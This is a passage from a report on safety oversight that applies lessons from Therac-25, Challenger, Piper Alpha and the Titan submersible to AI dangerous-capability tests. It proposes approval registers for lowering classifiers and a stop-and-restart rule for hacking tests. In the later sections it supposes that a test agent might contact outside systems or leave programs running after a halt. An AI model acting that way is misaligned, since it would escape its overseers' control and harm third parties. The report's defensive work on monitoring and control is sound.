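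The Therac-25 stopped in two ways when it detected a problem. A "suspend" forced the operator to reset the whole machine. A "pause", meant for lesser problems, let the operator carry on by pressing the P key, up to five times in a row. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One clinic had about 40 low-dose warnings on some days. An operator who pressed through ten a day would do so about 2,500 times in a working year without harming anyone. Instructors had told one operator that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

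In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, this operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed any edit begun and finished in that time, so the machine was left with a mix of the two settings. It fired, paused and reported "Malfunction 54". Its display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed P, as she always did, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she could not hear or see him. He died of his injuries five months later.

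The first shot had already delivered an overdose, and pressing the P key led to a second. At Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July, the operator had pressed the key repeatedly while the display indicated that no dose had reached the patient. The table gives Leveson and Turner's account of all six cases. A normal single treatment was about 200 rads (the rad was then the unit of absorbed radiation).

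| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | What AECL did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Blamed a small switch, though it could not reproduce the fault |
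| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer that needed surgery | Wrote that no malfunction could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died five months later | Told the physicist, by his account, that it knew of no overexposures |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault and told hospitals to disable an editing key |
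| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications, already terminally ill | Found another software fault and warned users nine days after the accident |

AECL's assurances were a common cause of failure because every hospital relied on them. In its February 1986 letter to Yakima, seven months after the injury in Hamilton, AECL wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries. It had also told hospitals that its changes after Hamilton had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima's physicist later said this claim was part of the reason the staff ruled out an overdose. Hospitals did not have to report injuries to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they learned about accidents elsewhere mainly by talking to each other.

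The Canadian radiation regulator proposed the right remedy before anyone died at Tyler. In November 1985 it asked AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction suspend the treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. AECL instead cut the permitted number of presses from five to three. The regulator, a consultant and the Hamilton hospital's lawyer had each also asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. In 1987, after the sixth overdose, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had routine treatment stopped until AECL added hardware to check the turntable and cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The changes also made every dose-related interruption require a full reset.

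Comparison with the Therac-20 gives much stronger evidence for hardware interlocks than the accidents alone. Its software had the same editing fault as the software at Tyler. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using the machine. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of correcting entries. The fault was only a nuisance there because the Therac-20's separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. The machines differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of another difference that would explain these results.

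Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on particular software bugs, since almost any complex program will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The 1987 fault at Yakima was unrelated to the one at Tyler. A counter that should have signalled a problem with the turntable returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. Fixing the Tyler bug would have left the Yakima bug in place, but an independent interlock would have prevented both accidents.

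Records were poor throughout. The hospital in Marietta had disabled the printout of treatment data at the time of its accident. When users asked for a printed log in 1987, AECL replied that the computer did not have enough memory. A count of how often operators pressed P to override an alarm would have been especially useful, because daily overrides mean that either the alarm or the machine is faulty. Both the operator and the supervisor should see that count.

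### The two-person rule

An interlock responds the same way whether or not someone has a good reason to lower a safeguard. Where people sometimes need to lower one, as in maintenance or testing, the usual protection is a two-person rule.

The two-man rule is best known from nuclear weapons. The US Air Force uses it to prevent one person from making a mistake, or doing something unauthorised, with a weapon or its critical parts, according to *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018). The launch site of the Titan II missile enforced the rule physically by requiring two keys to turn at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Russia's guards for nuclear weapons follow a three-person rule, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004).

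Scientific American's *No One Should Have Sole Authority to Launch a Nuclear Attack* describes a chain of command with a check at each step below the US president. Two people must each decode and authenticate a launch order, and everyone with nuclear duties must regularly pass an evaluation of their mental, physical and financial health. But the president can give the order without consulting anyone or passing any such evaluation, and about 400 land-based missiles could be launched within five minutes.

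The exception is justified by the need for speed. If an enemy could destroy American missiles before they left the ground, a president who had to consult others might lose the ability to respond, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack. Scientific American's editors reply that this danger has passed, because submarines would survive a first strike, and a 2012 Pentagon assessment found that even a surprise Russian attack would have little or no effect on the American ability to retaliate. They cite proposals that would require a president to consult senior members of Congress, or get congressional approval, before striking first. These rules would not affect retaliation, so the need for speed is a weak argument against them.

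The two officers who receive the order check whether it is genuine but have no role in deciding whether it is wise. Many two-person rules have the same limit, which is easy to miss when the paperwork shows two signatures. Before relying on a second approver, an overseer should find out what that person has to check and whether they may refuse a request they think is unwise.

### How much a second checker helps

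If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, the second will miss 10 per cent of the errors that the first missed, so together they will miss 1 per cent of all errors (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that 30 per cent of the first checker's misses have a cause that would also defeat the second, such as a false reading on a screen they both use. The second checker misses all of these errors and 10 per cent of the rest. The pair then misses

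0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.037,

or 3.7 per cent. Out of 1,000 errors, 37 get through, compared with 10 if the checkers were independent. The table shows what happens with more checkers of the same kind.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed if all are independent | Errors missed if 30% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.01% |

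In the right-hand column, adding checkers cannot reduce the share of errors missed below 3 per cent, because no checker catches those errors. A third checker reduces the share missed from 3.7 to 3.07 per cent. Keeping two checkers but giving them more separate information, so that only 10 per cent of misses share a cause, would reduce it to 1.9 per cent. An overseer with a limited budget should therefore usually make the second checker more independent before paying for a third.

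These percentages are illustrative, but engineers know the problem well. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) describes a common belief among programme managers that adding a backup component halves the chance of failure. According to the paper, this is true only if the components fail independently, which they rarely do. A backup still generally makes failure less likely.

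The calculation also assumes that each person works as carefully with a colleague as alone. If both relax because they expect the other to catch mistakes, and each now misses 32 per cent, the pair will miss about 10 per cent even if their errors are independent, which is no better than one careful person working alone.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear power stations and weapons sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. The first reason is common-cause failure, since each extra guard is another person who might secretly work for the attackers. The second is shirking, when guards leave the work to one another. The third is overcompensation, when people take more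 risks because they feel better protected.

Guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, according to a database cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. The guide also warns managers against assuming that employees they like are trustworthy.

Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, agreed with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance, but showed how much the result depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried reductions of 15 or 5 per cent of everyone's current effectiveness for each extra guard. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, these assumptions give the following chances of stopping it.

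| Guards | Sagan: lose 15 points each time | Bunn: lose 15% each time | Bunn: lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the whole force useless. He adds that there was no public data on how strong any of these effects are. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data.

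Extra people can also help in ways that Sagan's example leaves out. Some American guards said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. A force large enough to win might be more willing to fight. A very small force may have too few people for a two-person rule. Against three attackers, one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but would make little difference in a force of twenty.

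Sagan's argument therefore supports examining a second approver's work, but only weakly supports doing without one. Even in his example, adding a second guard improves security, which starts to decline with the third.

### Two tests of the rule

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended with the words "This is not a drill". The state's Emergency Management Agency had been holding an exercise. According to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), a supervisor had played a recorded script to the staff, and the employee who sent the alert thought the attack was real, although other workers knew it was an exercise. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert system, blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. Its final report said the state agency did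 not require a second officer to confirm an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*.

A second approver would probably have stopped the Hawaii alert, because colleagues in the room understood that it was an exercise, though the sender did not. At Chernobyl, by contrast, everyone on the shift lacked the same information about the rods. The recording in Hawaii might still have misled two people if both had missed the announcement that it was an exercise. The FCC advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in practice messages, which would remove part of that risk.

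Fowlkes (2018), the FCC's public safety chief, told a Senate committee in *This is Not a Drill* that the agency soon began requiring two people to approve tests as well as live alerts. This adds some delay to a real warning, when seconds may matter. In Hawaii, the delay was in withdrawing the false alert. The agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. It had no standard procedure for correcting a false alert. Anyone who requires two people to approve a dangerous step should make sure that one person can quickly undo it.

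On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had judged the co-pilot unfit to work, but he had hidden this from the airline. The captain could not get back in because, after the hijackings of September 2001, airlines had reinforced cockpit doors and given the people inside a way to refuse entry, to keep hijackers out.

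Three days later the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, so a member of the cabin crew would come in whenever a pilot left. In 2016 it relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. German airlines dropped the rule the following year. They argued that it did not make flights safer and that it caused the cockpit door to be open more often and for longer as cabin crew came and went.

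Even an untrained second person in the cockpit could have opened the door for the captain of flight 9525, which is all that was needed. But the airlines had reasonable objections to requiring one. A flight attendant may not recognise what a pilot is doing wrong or be able to stop it, and the rule gives many more people access to the cockpit. The accident record cannot settle the dispute, because pilots so rarely crash aircraft deliberately that several years without a case would prove little, with or without the rule. The second person needs training in the work if they are there to supply judgement, but much less if they are only there to open a door.

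### Approving an AI test with reduced safeguards

Developers have published more about who can copy a model than about who can lower its safeguards. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including one that requires two people to authorise access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. In 2024 OpenAI described an internal system that could require several people to approve access to sensitive resources, including weights, and could make permissions expire.

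These rules might not cover a dangerous-capability test. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's servers, with the classifiers switched off, never touches the weights. Someone at the developer has changed the settings for the evaluator's account, and a two-person rule for weights might not apply to that change. An overseer should ask separately who can access the weights and who can switch off the classifiers.

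Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August after that summer's test incidents, sets conditions for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They must isolate the test from the internet by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what it may and may not do, and run a monitor that can end the exercise. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, and that it had previously relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has also reduced the number of accounts with standing access, which lasts until someone removes it, to systems that hold model weights. The document does not require a second person to approve the reduction of safeguards.

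The people best placed to give that approval are often in different organisations. The developer knows most about what the model can do, while the evaluator knows most about the network around the test. If both must approve, each supplies information the other lacks, as the colleagues in Hawaii could have done. This helps less if both rely on the same document saying that the environment is sealed, because a mistake in it would mislead them both. At least one of them should check the isolation directly before approving. When a developer runs a test internally, the second approver should come from outside the team that wants the result and report to a different manager.

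A register for an outside hacking test might look like this:

| Safeguard | Who can lower it | Who sees the change | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Developer's test lead, with a security officer outside the team | Evaluator and the developer's safety staff, immediately | End of the approved test, or after seven days |
| Refusals learned in training (removed in a helpful-only model) | The same two people, for named testers only | Evaluator and safety staff; log of every session | When the named testers finish |
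| Isolation from the internet | Evaluator's security lead, with the developer's agreement | Both organisations, before the run starts | After each run, with a new check before the next |
| Monitor that can end a run | Nobody during a run | Both organisations, if it fails | Not applicable |

The seven-day limit is arbitrary, and people running a longer test could renew it. It is meant to make them ask for an extension, so that safeguards do not stay lowered because everyone has forgotten about them. Anthropic did something similar with its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. In spring 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and required each one it repaired to pass a new review before reuse. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments.

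Evaluators may run a test thousands of times, so a second person cannot realistically approve every run. That person can instead approve a configuration, which specifies the model, testers, environment and period, and any change to it would require a new approval. Software can enforce this by blocking any run that does not match the approved configuration. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends, which would be an interlock of this kind.

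Approvers may also become used to saying yes, as the Therac-25's operators became used to pressing the P key. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed training environments in use too long. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. The company's description does not include how many warnings the reviewers saw or what share they dismissed. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the monitors were producing too many false alarms or the reviewers were taking too little care.

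A developer could measure how well its approvers catch faulty requests by planting some among the real ones. Suppose it plants 200 and each of two approvers misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, about two requests should get past both. If seven or eight do, the mistakes probably share a cause, as in the 3.7 per cent example, and the developer can look for it in the information both approvers were using. Bunn similarly recommends mock attacks on nuclear sites, designed by people independent of the guard force, to replace assumptions about guards with data. He notes that guards in these exercises know they are being tested, which probably makes them more careful than usual. Planted requests would avoid much of this problem if the approvers could not tell them from real ones.

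## Deciding who can stop a test and who can restart it

A test can still go wrong after two careful people have approved it. Somebody then has to stop it, often within minutes and without knowing exactly what has happened. The authority to stop a test only helps if everyone already knows who holds it, because an employee who has to ask first may get an answer too late.

Stopping a test also needs much weaker evidence than restarting it. Suppose halting a test needlessly wastes $50,000, while letting a dangerous one continue would do $10 million of damage. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 50,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.5 per cent. A worried technician can have that much doubt without proof. Once the test has stopped, there is time to find out what happened, so it is reasonable to ask for far better evidence before it resumes.

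Restarting a test should also require more people to agree than stopping it. Suppose five people watch a test and each has an even chance of noticing a real danger, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. If three of the five must agree, it falls to 50 per cent. Letting one person stop a test also leads to more needless stops. If each watcher raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of safe runs, about 10 per cent of safe runs will be stopped. An organisation can tolerate this if it has a quick and sensible way to restart, which should need more than one person's agreement.

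If the same person can stop and restart an operation, anyone who wants it to continue knows whom to pressure. The managers who decided on the space shuttle Challenger's last launch faced this kind of pressure.

### Challenger: advice reversed in half an hour

Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and the US space agency, NASA, supervised the work from its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. On 27 January 1986, NASA postponed Challenger's launch until 9:38 the next morning because of strong crosswinds. The forecast for that time was 26°F (−3°C).

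Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon because they feared the cold would stiffen the rings and make them slower to seal, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. On the coldest launch until then, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas had blown soot past some of them. In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., one Marshall manager understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. The manager's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and later testified that he himself had decided not to take the matter higher.

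A second conference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the joints had no temperature limit and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He said the shuttle might not fly until April with such a limit. Someone also pointed out that hot gas had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The engineer Roger Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

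George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation. Instead its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and muted the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again with a sketch and photographs. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

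At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA staff had not heard the argument in Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund later explained his change of mind by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In a normal review, the contractor had to show that it was ready. This time the engineers had to prove that the rings would fail, and they could not, because the rings had never failed completely before.

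NASA also had a formal halt, but it had no effect. In July 1985, after damage showed that the main seal in a nozzle joint had failed on an earlier flight, the agency put a "launch constraint" on the flights that followed. Mulloy, who imposed these constraints, also waived them six times in a row before Challenger. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, Aldrich's superior at headquarters, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

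### Two explanations of the launch decision

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior officials. It thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if those officials had known all the facts. At about 11:30 the night before the launch, Mulloy called Aldrich to say that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but he did not mention the seals. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, though that was easier to say after the accident. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the disaster.

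Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who wrote of the "normalization of deviance", reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, the managers were following their organisation's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had found damage to the seals, analysed it through the official procedures and concluded each time that the risk was acceptable. By January 1986 they were used to flying with damaged seals, and an engineer who wanted to stop the launch needed numbers that Boisjoly did not have.

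Much of the Commission's evidence fits Vaughan's explanation. The Commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor the project managers at Marshall thought the damage was critical, and that the Marshall managers believed they had ample margin. Hardy described the teleconference as similar to many earlier discussions. Mulloy said that he had broken no launch rule, needed no waiver and had dealt with the matter at the proper level, although he had an obvious reason to say so. The Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol had "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk", which is close to Vaughan's view. Her account is less convincing on the reversed burden of proof, since both Boisjoly and Lund described it as the opposite of normal practice.

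The two explanations point to different remedies. If the problem was communication, a technical objection should automatically go to someone senior outside the project, and no manager should be able to declare it resolved before it gets there. If Vaughan is right, that senior person might also have accepted the risk after hearing that the shuttle had flown safely with damaged seals many times. The project then needs a limit written before the launch date creates pressure, and someone outside the group who counts how often the group has granted exceptions.

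A written limit would have helped under either explanation. If NASA had agreed in 1985 not to launch in colder conditions than it had already tested or flown in, Boisjoly would not have needed to prove anything the night before the launch. NASA might still have waived the limit, as Mulloy had waived the launch constraint, so someone other than the project manager would have needed to hold the power to waive it.

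### Piper Alpha: a careless restart and a late stop

A fire on the night of 6 July 1988 destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 people, as Macleod and Richardson recount in *Piper Alpha*. The disaster probably began when workers restarted a pump that was out of service for maintenance and missing a safety valve. The platform used permits to keep track of such work. But according to a blog post by moonmetrix, maintenance crews had got into the habit of signing a permit and leaving it in the control room or safety office, and the lead operators did not discuss suspended permits when shifts changed. Workers could therefore restart the pump without knowing why it had been shut down.

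Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that Occidental had been too easily satisfied with this system. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), the company took the absence of reported problems to mean that all was well.

Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, including Claymore, also owned by Occidental, and Texaco's Tartan. After the first explosion, at about 10 p.m., both kept pumping. Claymore's manager did not have permission from Occidental's control centre to shut down, and Tartan's manager was following his superior's instructions, according to The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 The Piper Alpha Disaster*. A shutdown was very expensive because restarting production would take several days.

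At about 10:20 p.m. the gas line to Tartan burst, releasing around three tonnes of gas a second, according to Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha*. Another gas line burst at 10:50, and the explosion destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its crew and six men the crew had just pulled from the sea. The line to Claymore burst at 11:20.

It is uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. The Maritime Executive claims that the fire would have burned out without the oil from the other platforms. But according to moonmetrix, stopping the gas sooner would almost certainly not have prevented the disaster, because the neighbouring platforms could not empty their high-pressure lines quickly enough. The delay in stopping the oil therefore mattered more than the delay in stopping the gas.

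The managers' hesitation is surprising because British law had required someone to be in charge of each offshore installation since 1971. The rule followed the 1965 collapse of the Sea Gem drilling rig, which killed 13 people. The inquiry into that accident called for an "unquestioned authority" on every rig, like the master of a ship. But an installation manager is responsible for the people aboard his own installation, and this fire was on another. Stop authority should explicitly cover harm to outsiders, including in AI tests, where an agent may damage another company's systems while the evaluator's own are working perfectly.

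The explosion also cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdowns. Anyone waiting for instructions would have waited longest when the danger was greatest. If the rule had required managers to stop pumping whenever they lost contact with a neighbouring platform that was on fire, they could have acted without instructions.

### Titan: an owner who judged his own safety

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded at a depth of more than 3,300 metres, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was also OceanGate's chief executive. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the accident preventable. Employees told the investigators that Rush was in effect the safety officer as well.

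OceanGate's 155-page safety manual let a Mission Director cancel any dive that looked unsafe, and three serious safety problems, or "strikes", were meant to cancel a dive automatically. Investigators found no dive that the company had cancelled under the strike system. The Mission Director reported to Rush, who could overrule him. In July 2021, with Titan near the wreck, the motors that drop its ballast weights failed. The Mission Director repeatedly gave instructions to release the whole weight tray so that Titan could surface. Rush refused because there was no spare tray for later dives. He proposed going back to the seabed and waiting up to 24 hours for corrosion to release the emergency weights. The crew eventually dropped some weights without losing the tray.

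Employees who tried to stop Titan lost their jobs. OceanGate's Director of Marine Operations, an experienced submersible pilot, inspected the first hull and its equipment, and on 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 items that needed attention. He said nobody should use the craft until the company had dealt with them, and he wanted more tests of the hull. Rush met him for two hours the next day and said the director's view of the right approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. Four days later OceanGate fired him. He complained under a law that protects seafarers who report hazards, but withdrew the complaint after OceanGate sued him.

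In spring 2019 the Director of Engineering refused to approve a Titanic expedition in the same hull, because it was flexing too much and the monitoring data looked alarming. His refusal alone was enough to block the expedition. Rush scheduled more test dives, and that May a pilot found a large crack. Rush then dismissed the director, who said Rush had told him that somebody had to take the blame and that it would not be Rush.

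After OceanGate built a new hull for Titan, passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022 as the submersible returned from its 80th dive, and its hull sensor readings shifted afterwards. The Director of Engineering left in early 2023, partly because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. Rush left the post empty for that year's expedition, and the Coast Guard concluded that this removed someone who might have blocked the expedition.

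Titan's automatic alarm did not solve this problem. Sensors in the hull counted bursts of sound, which could be a sign of damage. Employees said a pilot should abort a dive at 30 to 50 bursts, but the investigators could not find this rule in writing, and no pilot had ever aborted a dive because of the alarm. Rush had set the thresholds himself and rejected an audible warning. Nobody on the support ship could see the readings during a dive. A University of Washington engineer who worked on the project said the system could show whether a hull was still fit for the next dive but could not predict a sudden failure during one. The best time to stop Titan was therefore between dives, when somebody could have compared the readings from before and after the bang.

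The Coast Guard thought that a Director of Safety could have made incidents much less likely. That seems doubtful if Rush could have fired this director as easily as he fired the others. OceanGate's board could have protected the director, but the investigators found that it served mainly to lend the company credibility. Sharing the danger was not a substitute for independence either, since Rush was risking his own life on the hull.

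### Who can halt and restart under AI developers' frameworks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks and when they might pause work on a model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

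Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who may challenge them, who audits them and what the board oversees. The median there was 20 per cent, and the combined score would have been 75 per cent.

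| Finding by Stelling and colleagues | Why it matters for stopping a test |
|---|---|
| Unclear who has the final decision or a veto | Staff cannot tell whose order to follow |
| Eight of twelve companies scored zero for an executive in charge of risk | Nobody senior has safety as their main job |
| Seven of twelve scored zero for internal audit | Nobody independent checks whether the company followed its own rule |
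| Phrases such as "may consider" attached to pausing | The company can decide not to pause without breaking a promise |
| Several companies measure risk relative to competitors | One company's lower standard can justify another's |

The scores measure whether companies have written down a commitment, not how good it is, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from what is written. A developer could handle halts well without describing how. Its written rules could also have little effect, as happened with the veto and automatic cancellation rule in OceanGate's manual. Written rules are still necessary, because without them an overseer has nothing to compare with what staff did.

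The law may discourage precise promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a company that writes "will stop" takes on more legal risk than one that writes "may consider stopping". Regulators could remove the advantage of vague wording by specifying the minimum content of a stop rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic both named their decision-makers in the 2025 versions of their safety policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. One person can therefore proceed against the group's advice unless the board reverses the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that year required its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to make the final decision together and share it with the board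 before proceeding. This is closer to a two-person rule, though both people work for the company and face the same commercial pressure.

These provisions mainly concern whether to develop or release a model, a decision that can take days or weeks. They are little help to a technician who sees an agent connecting to a stranger's computer at three in the morning. Companies also revise the provisions often, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without clear justification. An overseer should therefore ask for the version in force on the day of a test and a list of changes since the previous one.

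### A model stop rule

The table sets out a stop rule for an outside hacking test in which the AI developer and the evaluator belong to different organisations. The times are illustrative, and both organisations should agree on them before the test begins.

| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent contacts any address outside the approved network; the monitor, the log or the link between the two organisations fails; or a named member of staff thinks the run is unsafe |
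| Who can stop | Any named person on duty at either organisation, alone, or the monitoring software |
| Time limit | None for contact outside the network, which ends the run immediately; ten minutes for a person to examine any other automatic warning |
| Default if nobody answers | The software ends the run and cuts off the agent's access |
| Restart after a false alarm | One approver from each organisation, neither from the team that wants the result, after both have read the log |
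| Restart after a real breach | The same two approvers, with a written cause and a tested repair, after at least 24 hours and after telling the overseer |
| Repeated halts | After a third halt for the same reason, only the overseer can approve a restart |

The default is the most important rule because it decides what happens when people are asleep or afraid to act. Having the software stop a run when nobody answers a warning usually wastes little time. Suppose a series of tests produces 40 harmless warnings a year that need an answer, and the staff on duty miss one in 20. The software would stop two runs needlessly, and if each stop wastes six hours, the tests would lose 12 hours a year.

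A person who stops a run should need only to write a sentence explaining why, not to prove that the run is dangerous. The people who want to restart it must show that the problem is gone. Before any decision to restart, someone should ask each member of the technical staff by name whether they object, and record the answers. Thiokol's managers never polled the engineers, and NASA took silence on the telephone line for agreement.

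A strict restart procedure can discourage people from stopping. On the North Sea platforms a shutdown meant days of lost production, and a technician whose halt will delay colleagues by a week may decide to wait. The table therefore has a quick route for false alarms, which two people could complete within an hour. The evaluator's contract should also pay for time lost to a halt, so that the evaluator doesn't lose money by stopping.

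Under this rule, the chief executive can stop a test but cannot restart one. Executives can keep the last word on many other matters, including whether to run the test at all, though they might object that their responsibility for the company should give them the last word here too. A hacking test would rarely need an urgent restart, because an overnight pause normally does no harm. If a delay would be dangerous, for example because the test is checking a repair to a flaw that criminals are already using, the overseer could approve an earlier restart.

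The people named in the rule also need protection from dismissal. A developer could require board approval to remove anyone who holds stop authority, and require the board to report to the overseer any such post that stays empty. Rush needed no board approval to fire the Director of Engineering or to leave the job vacant later.

Finally, the stop has to work. At Chernobyl the emergency shutdown button sped up the reaction for the first few seconds. Ending an AI run is less dangerous, but an agent may have started programs on several computers, and some could keep running after the main one stops. The two organisations should practise a halt before the first real run and again during the series, at least once at night and without warning the staff on duty. They should record the time from the trigger until the last program ends, and put off further runs if it is longer than they had assumed.

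## Keeping the government overseer apart from the promoter

Under the stop rule for an AI test, only the overseer can approve a restart after repeated halts. Overseers will find it hard to refuse if they lose something whenever testing slows down. This happens when the government has told their agency to help the industry grow as well as judge its safety, or when the agency collects money from the activity it inspects.

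Promoting an industry can affect an agency's safety decisions even if none of its officials are corrupt. Suppose that delaying a reactor for a year of extra tests costs the public $100 million, and that a serious accident would cost $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the tests lower the chance of an accident by more than 1 percentage point (100 million ÷ 10 billion). If the officials must also explain to politicians why the industry is behind schedule, and they mind this as much as losing another $100 million, they will order the tests only if they expect a reduction of more than 2 points. They may not notice the shift, because nobody can measure the reduction precisely and a slightly lower estimate is always defensible.

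Chernobyl's regulator, which belonged to the authorities that built the power stations, was an extreme case. The United States and Japan had similar arrangements and eventually broke up the agencies involved.

### The US Atomic Energy Commission

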